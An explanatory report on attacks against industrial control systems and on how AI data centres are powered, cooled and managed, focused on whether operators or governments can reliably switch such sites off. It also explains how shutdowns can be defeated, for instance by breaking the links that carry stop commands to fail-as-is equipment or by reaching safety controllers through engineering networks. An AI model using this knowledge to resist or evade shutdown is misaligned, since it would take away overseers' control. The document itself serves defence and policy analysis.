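# Attacks on industrial control systems and the physical control of AI compute

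## How an AI data centre is powered, cooled and controlled

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of specialised processors that train artificial intelligence models and run them for users. The processors turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so transformers, batteries, diesel engines, pumps and refrigeration machines make up much of any site. The computers that run this equipment closely resemble the industrial control systems that operate power grids, pipelines and refineries, which intruders have attacked repeatedly since about 2010. A few of these attacks broke machinery, as *Defending critical infrastructure* (Butrimas, 2022) recounts.

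AI's dependence on this machinery leads to three claims. The first is that an attacker could remotely damage an AI data centre through its power, cooling or server-management equipment. The second is that operators can protect a site against such attacks. The third is that an operator or a government can reliably switch a site off, even if an intruder controls its software. The public record of attacks on industrial equipment bears on all three, although most of that equipment was in power grids and plants, not data centres.

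The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would require the largest AI developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Its sponsor wants it passed before the current Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill names no breaker, valve or other physical means of shutdown, and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left unclear what such a switch would shut off. The law's value would therefore depend heavily on what the equipment in AI data centres can do.

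### The computers that run machinery

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from the information technology of offices and servers. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts building controls, door-access systems and industrial control systems as OT in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). An industrial control system is the OT that runs an industrial process, from the sensors to the operators' screens. Usage varies a little, and Butrimas reserves "OT" for the control room and "industrial control system" for the devices nearest the process.

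Most OT works in loops. A sensor in a coolant pipe sends the temperature to a controller, which compares it with a target, the set point, and changes the speed of a pump. The loop repeats every few milliseconds in some systems and every few minutes in others. Operators follow the process on a screen and can change the set point, but they do not take part in each cycle.

The controller in such a loop is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that reads sensors and drives machinery. It has a processor, memory and communication ports, and an engineer loads its instructions from another computer. A PLC acts on whatever readings it receives. Butrimas gives the example of the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which a bad sensor sent false data to a flight-control system that could override the pilots.

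In a data centre, many of these loops report to a building management system, the software and controllers that run a building's cooling, ventilation and often its power monitoring. NIST calls this a building automation system and also includes fire, lighting and door access. Offices and hospitals have these systems too.

Hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, a separate control system used only to bring a process to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, so it should keep working if the ordinary controls fail. Some modern versions communicate with the ordinary controls or share a device with them, which weakens the separation. According to NIST, safety instrumented systems are typically found in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear processes. A data centre relies on more modest protections, such as fire systems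 and the trip settings of its breakers.

OT also lasts longer than the servers it supports. NIST puts the lifetime of ordinary computing components at three to five years and that of OT at 10 to 15, sometimes longer. A hall could therefore be on its third generation of AI processors while the chillers still run on their original controllers. Updating those controllers is slow because operators often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead and test the new software before installing it.

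### From the grid to the rack

Electricity reaches a large site at medium or high voltage. A transformer steps it down, to about 480 volts in one common arrangement described in *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026). A conventional transformer is an iron core with copper windings. It contains no computer and accepts no commands, though relays around it detect faults, and an oil-filled one usually has a spring-loaded valve that relieves pressure without electronics. This may change with solid-state transformers, which do the same job in less space using fast electronic switches. A controller governs how much power each part of the device passes, so operators who adopt them will add software to the one stage that had none.

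Current flows from the transformer through switchgear, the cabinets of circuit breakers that connect and disconnect parts of the site. A medium-voltage breaker usually opens on a signal from a protective relay. In modern switchgear, the relay is a small computer that measures current and voltage and sends a trip signal when a reading crosses a limit. According to NIST, these relays can act on their own local programming. Many also accept commands from a control room. Smaller low-voltage breakers often have a mechanical trip, which uses a metal strip that bends as it heats or an electromagnet that releases a latch. Fuses need no signal. A technician can open most breakers by hand.

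If the grid fails, batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) carry the load until generators start. In the usual "online" type, electronics run by the UPS's own controller convert the incoming alternating current to direct current, keep the battery charged, and convert the current back for the servers, so the supply continues without a gap. A separate controller detects the loss of voltage and starts the generators, which are usually diesel, and a transfer switch moves the load to them once their output is steady.

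The backup power system also has devices that work without software. Batteries have fuses and hand-operated isolators, a UPS normally has a manual bypass, and some engines have a mechanical governor or an overspeed trip. These devices can protect a machine or let a technician disconnect it, but keeping a whole site running through a power cut requires working controllers.

Backup batteries are also starting to be used outside emergencies. Song and colleagues cite a study estimating that they are in use for less than 0.1% of their operational lifespan, which makes other uses attractive. Manufacturers now sell two-way UPS systems that support the grid and smooth out the power swings of processors working in step. These uses require more coordination with other systems than backup alone, and so probably more network connections.

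Inside the rack, the voltage falls in stages to 48 volts, then around 12, then about one volt at the chip. Delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current, so a one-megawatt rack fed at 48 volts would need roughly 20,000 amperes. For that reason, designers are moving to 800-volt direct current within the rack. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI processors, reports that this needs 45% less copper than a 415-volt alternating supply. The last regulators before the chip respond in less than a microsecond, which is too fast for an operator to control from a screen, so circuits on the server tray control them. Fuses and similar parts provide protection that doesn't depend on software. Some racks also contain batteries, so a row of servers may keep running for a while after its power feed fails.

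### From the chip to the outside air

Air used to cool most server chips, but it cannot remove enough heat from densely packed AI racks, so liquid is replacing it. A pump pushes coolant through a metal plate on top of the chip and on to a coolant distribution unit, where the heat passes into the building's water loop. Large refrigeration machines called chillers cool that water, and cooling towers then release the heat to the outside air. The whole cooling system can use 10 to 20% of a site's power, according to Song and colleagues.

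Each machine in the cooling system generally has its own controller. The one in the coolant distribution unit sets pump speeds and valve positions, and the one in the chiller runs the compressor. The building management system supervises these controllers, setting target temperatures and determining how many chillers and fans should run.

The devices without software are mostly protective. A relief valve opens when pressure rises too far, a pressure switch can stop a compressor, and staff can turn many valves by hand. Non-digital thermometers and pressure gauges can still read correctly when the screens are wrong. NIST recommends that operators count such devices when they assess risk, but cautions that they may require someone to go to the equipment and that people react more slowly than automatic controls. A relief valve also cannot provide cooling, so if the pumps stop, the heat stays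 near the chips. The remaining protection is the processor's own circuitry, which in most designs slows the chip and then shuts it down when it gets too hot.

Cooling also lags behind computing, because a training job can change its power draw in a fraction of a second while water takes far longer to carry the heat away. Song and colleagues point out that this delay matters most where the software that schedules jobs works independently of the cooling controllers.

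### The servers and their management network

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST publication, divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones. The computing zone holds the processors and the fast network that joins them. The storage zone keeps training data and models. Users' requests come in through the access zone, and administrators configure and monitor everything from the management zone.

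The management zone matters most for physical control because it connects to the baseboard management controllers. A baseboard management controller is a small computer on a server board that runs independently of the server's main operating system. It usually uses a separate network, so an administrator can reach a server that has crashed. Through it, the administrator can remotely switch the server on and off, change how it starts up, install new firmware (the low-level software built into hardware) and read its temperature, power draw and fan speeds.

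This lets operators turn off thousands of servers from one desk without touching a breaker, but it depends on software at every step. To cut power without software, they have to go further upstream and open a breaker or pull a plug.

Guo and Tomlinson leave the OT for power and cooling to a separate NIST effort, and data centres themselves often have a similar division. One set of computers runs the building, another manages the servers, and a third assigns jobs to processors. Different staff may look after each. A claim that someone "controls" a data centre is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of these systems the person can command.

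### What happens when control is lost

A fail-safe design goes to its safe state when power, signal or control is lost. In a gas hob with a flame sensor, for example, the heat of the flame keeps the gas valve open, and a spring closes the valve if the flame goes out. A fail-as-is design stays in its current state when control is lost. For example, a smart light bulb that is on when the home's wireless network fails stays on.

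Industrial designers make this choice for each valve. *Can a Fail-Open Valve Fail Closed?* (2020), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), explains that plant drawings often mark each valve as fail-open, fail-closed or fail-in-last-position. Its example is a chilled-water valve on a chemical reactor, which the designers made fail-open so that cooling would continue through a power failure. In the incident that prompted the bulletin, the valve did not fail as specified, so a test is better evidence of how a valve will fail than a label on a drawing.

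What counts as safe in a data centre depends on the danger its designer had in mind. Owners usually worry about interruptions, so batteries and generators keep the servers running when the grid fails. For someone worried about an AI system that nobody can stop, the safe state is the servers being off, so a building that is safe by the owner's definition can be very unsafe by this one.

A second limit of fail-safe design is that it may not protect against false commands. *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006), a Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) engineering standard, deals with the loss of electrical power, air supply or control signal. A design that responds only to these losses will not respond to a false command, because the power is on and the signal is present.

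An interlock prevents an action, or forces a stop, when a set condition holds. Many transfer switches, for instance, have a mechanical link that keeps the generator and the grid from feeding the same circuit at once. Other interlocks are only code in a PLC, and anyone who can rewrite the program can remove them. A site described as having interlocks may have either kind.

### Four meanings of physical control

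"Physical control" of AI computing can mean four things, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

Keeping a site running is the most demanding task, since power, cooling, server management and job scheduling all have to work together. Spare equipment makes this easier. The claim about protection is that the site will keep running, at least for its owner.

A site is stopped when its processors stop computing. Losing a single stage is enough to cause this if nothing can replace it, but a well-built site has many backups. If an attacker opens the grid breaker, the batteries and generators can still supply power. Software also provides backups, such as the recovery systems Guo and Tomlinson describe, which restart failed tasks so that one broken processor does not halt a training run.

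Undamaged servers can start again as soon as somebody closes a breaker or sends a power-on command. To keep them off for a month, an authority has to control everyone and everything that could do either, perhaps by locking a switch, posting a guard or removing a part. A site can be reliably switched off only if an authority can maintain this control as well as carry out the initial shutdown.

A site is destroyed when its equipment cannot return to service without repair or replacement, even if the processors are intact. Song and colleagues cite the International Energy Agency's finding that average delivery times for large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, so losing one could leave a hall of working chips idle for a long time. That might be enough for an attacker, but a regulator who wanted a pause could not reverse the damage with a later order.

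## Attacks that broke equipment, and how good the evidence is

Attackers have stopped industrial equipment many times, but few public cases involve destroying it, and writers tend to cite the same ones. The evidence for these cases varies widely. A criminal court examined one, while another depends largely on a video the attackers released. Judging whether an AI data centre could lose its chillers or generators to a remote attack depends on knowing which cases are well supported.

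### Grading the evidence

Four kinds of evidence appear in these cases. The most useful is forensic analysis, in which investigators examine the malware, logs or broken machines and publish enough for others to check. A court record contains testimony and exhibits that the defence had a chance to challenge, but an indictment is weaker because it contains only the prosecutors' allegations. An official statement without details is only as credible as the agency that issued it. Attackers' own claims are the weakest, since a group that wants attention has a reason to exaggerate.

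*German Steel Mill Cyber Attack* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2014), a case study for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, rates each incident on two scales. The first rates the credibility of the report from zero to five (confirmed), and the second rates how much technical information is public. The two scores can differ a good deal, because a trustworthy agency may report serious damage but give too little detail for anyone to work out whether the same thing could happen elsewhere.

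Claims about the same reported attack can also deserve different evidence grades. For example, there may be excellent evidence that someone broke into a network but poor evidence that the intrusion damaged a machine.

| Case | Best public evidence | Physical effect | Preparation | What limited the harm | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy sewage system, Australia, 2000 | Court record | Spill of about 800,000 litres of raw sewage | About two years supervising the system's installation | Technicians corrected faults station by station; police caught the attacker | The exact volume of the spill |
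| Aurora test, United States, 2007 | Government experiment | Loss of a 27-ton generator | A laboratory planned and ran the test | It involved one machine on a test site | How many working sites had the same weakness |
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | Forensic analysis of the malware | Loss of about 1,000 centrifuges | Detailed knowledge of one plant and a way into its isolated network | Iran had thousands of centrifuges and could replace broken ones | The exact losses |
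| German steel mill, made public in 2014 | Official statement without details | "Massive" damage after a blast furnace could not shut down properly | Knowledge of the mill's controls and of steelmaking | Unknown | The victim, date and cost, and whether the attackers intended the damage |
| Khuzestan Steel, Iran, 2022 | Attackers' claim and video; the company admitted a stoppage | A fire, according to the attackers | Probably inside knowledge of the plant | Production lines were idle, according to company insiders | Whether the attack caused the fire, and what the fire damaged |

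### A sewage system and a test generator

In Maroochy Shire, a district of about 120,000 people in Queensland, a central computer controlled 142 sewage pumping stations. Starting in February 2000, pumps stopped when they should have been running, alarms did not reach the central computer, and staff lost contact with some stations. Abrams and Weiss's *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, which draws largely on the court record, traces the faults to Vitek Boden. He had supervised the system's installation for a contractor, and the council had then refused him a job. Boden used the contractor's equipment to send false commands to the stations. Raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel, and killed marine life.

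Staff at first blamed installation errors. They reinstalled the software, but the settings kept changing, and an investigator who recorded the system's traffic concluded that a person was responsible. Technicians had to correct the faults at each affected station, which was expensive. The faults stopped on 23 April, when police pulled over Boden's car and found the contractor's equipment inside. A court sentenced him to two years in prison. The attribution is unusually secure because Boden argued that malfunctions or employee mistakes could explain some of the messages, and engineers gave evidence in response.

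The case is weaker evidence of what outsiders could do. Witnesses testified that the intruder probably knew the system better than the council's own technical staff, and the utility had no cyber defences. A data centre would normally have some defences, but contractors also install its pumps and controllers, and they may leave with the same kind of knowledge.

The Maroochy record does not show that any machine broke. The first public demonstration that commands alone could wreck a large machine was the Aurora test in March 2007, in which Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, destroyed a generator. Joe Weiss, a control-systems engineer who also co-wrote the Maroochy study, recalls in Control Global's *Control system cyber attacks have become more stealthy and dangerous* (2019) that nearly all earlier attacks and demonstrations had interrupted service, and that many in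 industry therefore did not take the threat seriously. In Control Global's *Kinetic cyberattacks damage equipment*, he explains that the laboratory wanted to show that a cyberattack could do as much damage as a physical one.

Aurora is good evidence that an attack can damage a generator, and a data centre's backup generators are of the same general kind. But it is poor evidence of how often an attacker could do the same, because the laboratory chose the generator, had access to it and did not have to avoid detection. Weiss writes in Control Global's *Cyberattacks causing kinetic damage are neither new nor uncommon* that at least one later incident of the same type appears to be malicious, but he does not identify it.

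### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet malware sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Centrifuges are cylinders that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its lighter and heavier atoms. *Looking Back to Look Forward* (Miller, Staves and colleagues, 2021), a review of 43 attacks on industrial systems, reports that the malware altered the centrifuges' speeds until they failed. *The Story of the Secret Cyber Attack on Iran's Nuclear Sites* (2025) attributes the operation to US and Israeli intelligence and puts the losses at more than 1,000 centrifuges.

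While the centrifuges were failing, operators saw normal readings on their screens. Control Global reports that the damage was mistaken for ordinary malfunctions for about a year. Weiss says that plants train their operators to trust these displays. Someone at Natanz could have shut the machines down by hand but had no reason to. The usefulness of a manual stop therefore depends on the information that reaches the person beside it. For this reason, Weiss wants plants to have separate sensors that an intruder on the main network cannot alter. The non-digital gauges that NIST recommends counting as safeguards serve a similar purpose.

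The evidence for how Stuxnet worked is good because the malware spread beyond its target, and analysts in different countries could study the same code and check one another's conclusions. Antivirus researchers found it in 2010, and Miller and colleagues cite an estimate that it had infected 14,000 computers in Iran alone. The evidence for centrifuge losses is weaker, since Iran has never published a full account and the usual figure of about 1,000 is an outside estimate.

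*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, treats Stuxnet as the moment when a fear that theorists had discussed for decades came true. The operation was very demanding because its designers needed to know how one particular plant worked and had to reach a network with no internet connection. Even then the plant survived, because Iran had thousands of centrifuges and could replace those that broke. An AI data centre also has thousands of interchangeable processors but far fewer large transformers and chillers, so losing a few of those could matter more there.

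### The German steel mill

The second most famous case comes from a few lines in an annual report by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2014* (2014). The report describes a targeted attack on an unnamed German steelworks. The attackers got into the office network and from there into the production networks. Individual control components, and then whole installations, failed more and more often. As a result, staff could not shut down a blast furnace in a controlled way, and the plant suffered massive damage. The BSI judged that the attackers had detailed knowledge of the plant's control systems and of steelmaking.

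Lee and colleagues gave the story four out of five for credibility, because the BSI had a record of accuracy, and two out of five for technical detail. They had no second source. They also concluded that the attackers probably meant to cause the damage. The BSI did not draw that conclusion, and its wording is also consistent with spies breaking something by accident.

The press was less cautious. By January 2015, *Wired* was calling the mill the second "confirmed" case of its kind after Stuxnet. The security blog flyingpenguin reproduced the headline and objected to it. That September, a trade publication reported that the attack was most likely an inside job and that malware called Havex was involved. Its sources were anonymous, and one admitted to having no proof. Lee replied that neither the BSI nor the victim had released any more information, so nobody could say which theory was most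 likely. The BSI report that described the mill attack had a separate entry on Havex, which it described as a tool for collecting information and did not connect with the mill.

Later accounts still added details. Idaho National Laboratory, in its *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), named the victim as the steelmaker ThyssenKrupp and the furnace as Schwelgern 2 in Duisburg. It chose that furnace because the company had announced on 16 May 2014 that the furnace would be out of service for several weeks. The laboratory blamed Havex, estimated the damage at $4 million and lost revenue at another $6 million, and reconstructed the attack in 20 steps with 454 signs that staff might have noticed. The Register's *Real deal* (2016) records that Bloomberg had earlier named ThyssenKrupp, citing unnamed sources, and that the company had denied it.

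That announcement survives, and it suggests that the attack did not make the work on the furnace necessary. ThyssenKrupp Steel Europe's *First campaign ends after 21 years* (2014) describes a complete replacement of the lining of Schwelgern 2, which the company had planned for a year and a half and expected to cost more than €200 million. The furnace was not due to cool down until the middle of June. The company had restarted another furnace in October 2013, saying it would cover the production lost during the work. Idaho National Laboratory dates the intrusion to early 2014, after these preparations had begun.

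ThyssenKrupp may still have been the victim, but this removes the main reason for choosing Schwelgern 2. Despite the laboratory's long reconstruction, the only public evidence for the damage is still a credible agency's short statement, as it was in 2014.

### The Iranian steelworks

In late June 2022 a cyberattack hit three Iranian steel companies. One of them, the state-owned Khuzestan Steel, said it had stopped production (Debre 2022, *Cyberattack Forces Iran Steel Company to Halt Production*). A group called Predatory Sparrow claimed responsibility, released a video and said it had caused a serious fire. In *Predatory Sparrow*, Tidy describes what appears to be security-camera footage of workers leaving part of the plant before a machine spews molten steel and flames. The other two companies acknowledged no damage or stoppage, according to SecurityWeek.

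Middle East Metals reported that Khuzestan's chief executive called the attack unsuccessful and said the company had prevented structural damage to its production lines. But insiders in IranWire's *Hacking Group Predatory Sparrow Takes Down Steel Plants in Iran* said the lines happened to be off because of limits on the electricity supply, and that the damage would have been worse if they had been running. One insider expected the restart to take about two days.

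The molten steel in the video is hard to explain if the lines were idle, unless the fire was in a part of the works that was still running or the footage came from another time. The stoppage is the best-supported claim, because the company admitted it against its own interest. The fire is plausible, but the evidence on whether the attackers caused it and whether it destroyed anything expensive comes from two parties who both had reasons to mislead. No independent investigator has published an examination of the plant.

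Omree Wechsler, a cyber expert at Tel Aviv University, told The Jerusalem Post that such an attack probably required intelligence work inside the facilities, and possibly physical access. If so, the operation, like Stuxnet and Maroochy, needed knowledge that an outsider could not easily get remotely.

### Koelemij, Weiss and what counts as damage

In July 2025, Sinclair Koelemij, a specialist in industrial security, argued in an article called "The Hype Machine" that Stuxnet is still "the only fully documented cyber-induced hardware failure". He allowed that the German mill might become the second if independent evidence appeared. He also dismissed two pipeline explosions that security writers often cite, one in the Soviet Union in 1982 and one in Turkey in 2008. He advised engineers to stay sceptical until someone produces evidence as good as that for Stuxnet.

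Weiss replied in Control Global's *There have been many publicly documented control system cyberattacks*. He argued that Koelemij had missed many cases because most occurred outside process industries such as oil and chemicals. He listed ten examples from water, power, paper, food and other sectors, and wrote that all of them had caused physical damage and were on the public record. He suspected that the security industry ignored them because nobody had discovered them by monitoring networks.

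Weiss and Lee agree on more than this exchange suggests. Both exclude ransomware, which locks up office computers and may lead a company to stop its plant as a precaution. Weiss also lists the two pipeline explosions and the German mill as "cause unknown" in his database, although in Control Global in 2022 he had attributed the Soviet explosion to sabotaged software. Lee had called the Turkish pipeline story false in 2015.

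Most of the remaining gap comes from how Koelemij and Weiss define "damage". Koelemij counts hardware that failed. Weiss's heading refers to physical damage, but his stated test is whether an attack had physical "impacts", which is much easier to meet. He includes Maroochy, where the spill caused serious pollution but the pumps worked again once technicians had corrected them. He now puts the spill at more than 250,000 gallons (about 950,000 litres), somewhat more than in his earlier study. In Texas in 2024, a pro-Russian group tampered with two water facilities and made water overflow. Both cases meet Weiss's test but not Koelemij's.

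Other entries on Weiss's list have less to do with broken equipment. A former employee of a rural water district changed pump settings for 40 minutes, and Weiss mentions no damage. The effects of such intrusions can be hard to establish even after an investigation. Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Kansas Water Utility* (2025), which covers a similar case, concludes only that some systems may have been unavailable until staff restarted them. Weiss also includes a 2011 intrusion that made a government building too warm, and false readings from radiation monitors near Chernobyl in 2022, which he believes hackers caused. In the 2023 poultry-plant case, prosecutors accused a former technician of altering the levels of cleaning chemicals and disabling alarms. This was dangerous, but Weiss himself calls it only a "potential crisis".

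The strangest entry covers millions of cars whose makers hid illegal emissions software in them. The authorities fined the carmakers and the developer of the control devices that ran the software. But the cars came with the software installed and nobody had broken into them, so a data centre's owner can't learn anything about intruders from the case.

Weiss has also changed how he describes the attacks on Ukraine's power grid. He lists them as causing physical damage, but in 2019 he described those of 2015 and 2016 as outages in which the attackers chose not to damage equipment.

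Two entries come closer to Koelemij's standard. In 2014 a paper mill dismissed a systems administrator, who then logged in remotely and caused more than $1 million in damage "to the mill and its operations". A court convicted him, so there is no serious doubt that the attack happened, but the quoted damage could include lost production as well as broken machines. The other entry is a water pump in the American Midwest that burned out in 2011 after somebody connected to its control system from Russia. Weiss cites a report from a fusion centre, an office where state and federal agencies share intelligence. His description matches an incident in Illinois in which the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI later found no evidence of an intrusion. A contractor on holiday in Russia had made the connection.

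None of the ten entries, then, is a clear case of an outside attacker destroying a machine. Koelemij has the stronger argument on the narrow question, though his claim depends heavily on the words "fully documented". Miller and colleagues include a case that neither man raised in this exchange. In 2008 a fourteen-year-old in the Polish city of Lodz used a home-made device to switch tram tracks, derailing four trams, one of which hit another. The derailments clearly count as physical damage, even if the public evidence is weaker than it is for Stuxnet.

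Definitions also explain why published totals differ so much. Waterfall Security Solutions, a company that sells protection for industrial systems, counted 68 attacks in 2023 that had physical consequences, affecting more than 500 sites. Most of these were stoppages that followed attacks on ordinary office computers, according to Urgent Communications' *Cyberattacks wreaking physical disruption on the rise*. Weiss's private database, which includes accidents as well as attacks, had about 1,100 incidents in 2019 and nearly 12 million in 2022, almost certainly because he changed what he counts.

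Someone assessing an AI data centre may need both definitions. Weiss's wider one is useful to an owner worried about interruptions, because an overheated hall stops earning money even if no chips are damaged. Koelemij's narrower one is better for assessing claims that an attacker could shut down a site for months, since an outage that long usually means hardware has to be repaired or replaced.

### Attacks that never enter the record

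Weiss makes a better argument when he says that attacks can go unrecognised. In Control Global's *What have we learned since Stuxnet* (2025), he notes that sensors, valves and drives keep no records that would let an investigator tell an attack from a fault, and that engineers have little training in looking for attacks. Past incidents partly support him. Staff at Maroochy blamed installation errors, staff at Natanz blamed bad centrifuges, and operators restarted a Saudi plant in 2017 without realising that the Triton malware had shut it down. Weiss and Weissberger repeat the argument in *Key Differences Between Network Cybersecurity and Control System Cybersecurity* (2026), where they call the neglect of such incidents a governance failure.

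The same ambiguity would exist in a data centre. The BSI observed in 2014 that power and cooling faults in the German government's data centres often caused hours of disruption despite the emergency power arrangements, with no attacker involved. An attack that looked like one of these faults might never be investigated.

Attacks can look like accidents, but that does not show that any particular accident was an attack. Weiss has raised the possibility of a cyberattack after gas-plant explosions and fires at food factories, based on little more than the fact that a successful attack would look like an equipment failure. The same reasoning would apply to any equipment failure. He has also listed data-centre fires and damaged chiller motors among the effects of cyberattacks without naming a case. Those claims would matter a great deal to this subject if he could document them.

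Other attacks stay hidden because the victims keep them secret. German companies had no duty to report serious incidents to the BSI in 2014, and the agency believed that many went unreported. It cited a study of industrial espionage in which victims called in outside experts or a government body in only about a quarter of cases and went to the police or prosecutors in 5%. Lee adds that sensational coverage makes companies even less willing to share what they know, because they expect journalists to distort it.

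The known cases are not a representative sample. They became public because police caught someone, the malware spread, an agency chose to speak or the attackers wanted publicity. Former insiders are probably over-represented, since investigators know where to look for them. Cases where a careful state quietly broke a few machines would be missing, as would most failed attempts. Without a count of the failures, nobody can work out how often such attacks succeed, so the known cases show that remote destruction is possible but can't be used to estimate the odds of it at any given site.

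## Attacks that took away control or disabled safety systems

After most attacks on industrial equipment, the machines work again once staff regain control. Engineers call it "loss of view" when operators can no longer see what the equipment is doing, and "loss of control" when they can no longer command it. Machinery may keep running during both, so a plan to switch off a data centre remotely could fail.

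### Ukraine's power grid, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control-room computers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. Operators at one company watched the cursor move across a screen and could not regain control of it. The intruders also cut the backup power at two control centres, so the staff there lost power too, and wrecked the software in devices that carried commands to the substations.

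Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. But more than two months later, the companies' control centres were still not fully working, and staff were operating some breakers by hand. According to *How a blackout could put Britain four meals away from anarchy*, experts believe the attackers meant to send a message and could have done more serious damage.

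Lee, Assante and Conway, who had also assessed the German steel mill case, concluded that the intruders had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months before this attack. The final step, opening the breakers, is a routine operation that required little engineering knowledge. The intruders needed the time mainly to steal passwords, learn each company's control software and prepare to slow the recovery.

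The second attack hit a single transmission substation north of Kyiv on 17 December 2016. It cut off about a fifth of the city's electricity for a little over an hour, until staff again restored the supply by hand. This time malware, which researchers named Industroyer or CrashOverride, sent the commands to the breakers automatically.

The malware also had a component for disabling protective relays. Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that this was the real purpose of the attack. He thought the attackers expected staff to rush to reconnect the lines by hand, and wanted the relays disabled by then so that a surge could damage the equipment. The component did not work, apparently because of programming mistakes. Slowik's account is an interpretation based on the code and the order of events. If he is right, Weiss is wrong to say that the attackers in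 2016 chose not to damage equipment, because they tried and failed.

US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020 over both blackouts and several other attacks, but no court has tested the evidence.

### Triton

In June 2017 a safety controller tripped and part of a petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia shut down. Journalists later identified the complex as Petro Rabigh, on the Red Sea coast. The people who examined the controller suspected an ordinary fault, so the plant restarted. On 4 August several safety controllers tripped together and the plant stopped again. Investigators then found malware, later called Triton, on the computer that engineers used to program those controllers.

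The controllers were part of the plant's safety instrumented system. They protected burners and sulphur recovery units, where a failure could cause an explosion or release hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas. Triton was the first publicly known malware designed to interfere with a safety instrumented system.

Although the safety system had its own controllers, the intruders could reach it because the computer that programmed them was connected to the plant's wider control network. A poorly configured firewall let the intruders into that network from the company's office computers, where they may have been since 2014. The controllers also had a key switch that blocks program changes when set to "run", but staff had left it in the position that allows changes.

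The plant stopped because of a feature designed to catch processor failures rather than intrusions. Each safety controller had three processors that ran the same program and compared results. When the attackers altered the controllers' software, a check between the processors failed. The controllers treated this as an internal fault and shut the process down, as a fail-safe design should when it can't confirm that it is working correctly.

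FireEye, the security company that investigated, believed that the attackers had triggered the shutdown by accident, because they already had access to the ordinary controls and could have stopped the plant with much less effort. They were more likely trying to gain the ability to disable the safety system, perhaps before causing a dangerous condition through the ordinary controls. US prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute over the attack, but that charge has not been tested in court either.

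Triton is often cited as a success for fail-safe design, and the controllers did protect the plant. But their three processors protect against the random failure of one of them. They protect much less against a malicious program that all three accept, and more careful attackers might have written one. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event, here an intruder reaching one computer, disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Anyone assessing a safeguard therefore needs to know who can change its program and from where, as well as whether it has its own hardware.

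The first shutdown also protected the plant only briefly. Nobody recognised the cause, so the intruders kept their access for another two months and tried again. After a safety system stops a process, people have to work out why before they restart it.

An emergency stop for an AI data centre could have the same weakness if engineers maintained it from the network that runs the building. Such a site might also keep running after a fault. The Saudi controllers stopped the process when they detected an internal fault, but a UPS with an internal fault usually switches to bypass and keeps powering the servers.

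### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyber response teams, investigated. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

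At the wind and solar farms, the attackers disabled the devices that send readings to the grid operator's control room and receive its commands. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* describes the result as a loss of view and control. The farms kept generating electricity. The attackers' access also put generation at risk, according to CERT Polska, but the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 sites had stopped.

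A stop command from a grid operator would not have reached the farms over those links that day. The farms were fail-as-is, meaning they stayed in their current state when they lost contact. This was a sensible choice for a power system in winter, because if the farms had been designed to stop when they lost contact, the attackers could have switched off all 30 by breaking their communications.

An AI data centre whose owner wants it to keep running would probably make the same choice. An intruder could then defeat a remote shutdown order by breaking the devices that deliver it, without needing to understand the site's power or cooling. Someone could still open a breaker by hand, probably sooner than in Poland, where a technician would have had to travel to each of the attacked substations, which are typically unmanned.

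In two cases the attackers also disabled protective relays, which then would not restart. Generation continued, so some equipment may have run for a time with less protection than its owners believed. If a short circuit had occurred on a line protected by one of those relays, another device would have had to clear it. An attack can therefore remove both control and protection while nothing at the site looks wrong.

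The attack had no physical effects at the large heat plant. Investigators found traces there from March 2025 of intruders who had shown particular interest in the plant's industrial systems. On 29 December attackers released malware to erase the plant's data, but the plant's security software detected and blocked the malware. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group carried out both the earlier intrusion and the December attack.

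The attackers did disrupt a smaller heat plant, which serves about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* first disclosed this in August 2026. At about 7 a.m. the attackers stopped several of the plant's PLCs and locked staff out of them. A steam turbine and the process water treatment system shut down. About half an hour later, staff began wiping the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. The interruption was short and no customer lost heat or electricity, although the attackers remained in the network until about 10 a.m.

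Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant that day, so the company assumed that one of their engineers had made a mistake. It reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks that day, but it needed more than three months to establish what had happened, partly because the quick recovery had erased the controllers' logs. Without the other attacks, the stoppage might have remained recorded as a contractor's error. This case is much better evidence for Weiss's argument that attacks go unrecognised than the explosions and fires he has speculated about.

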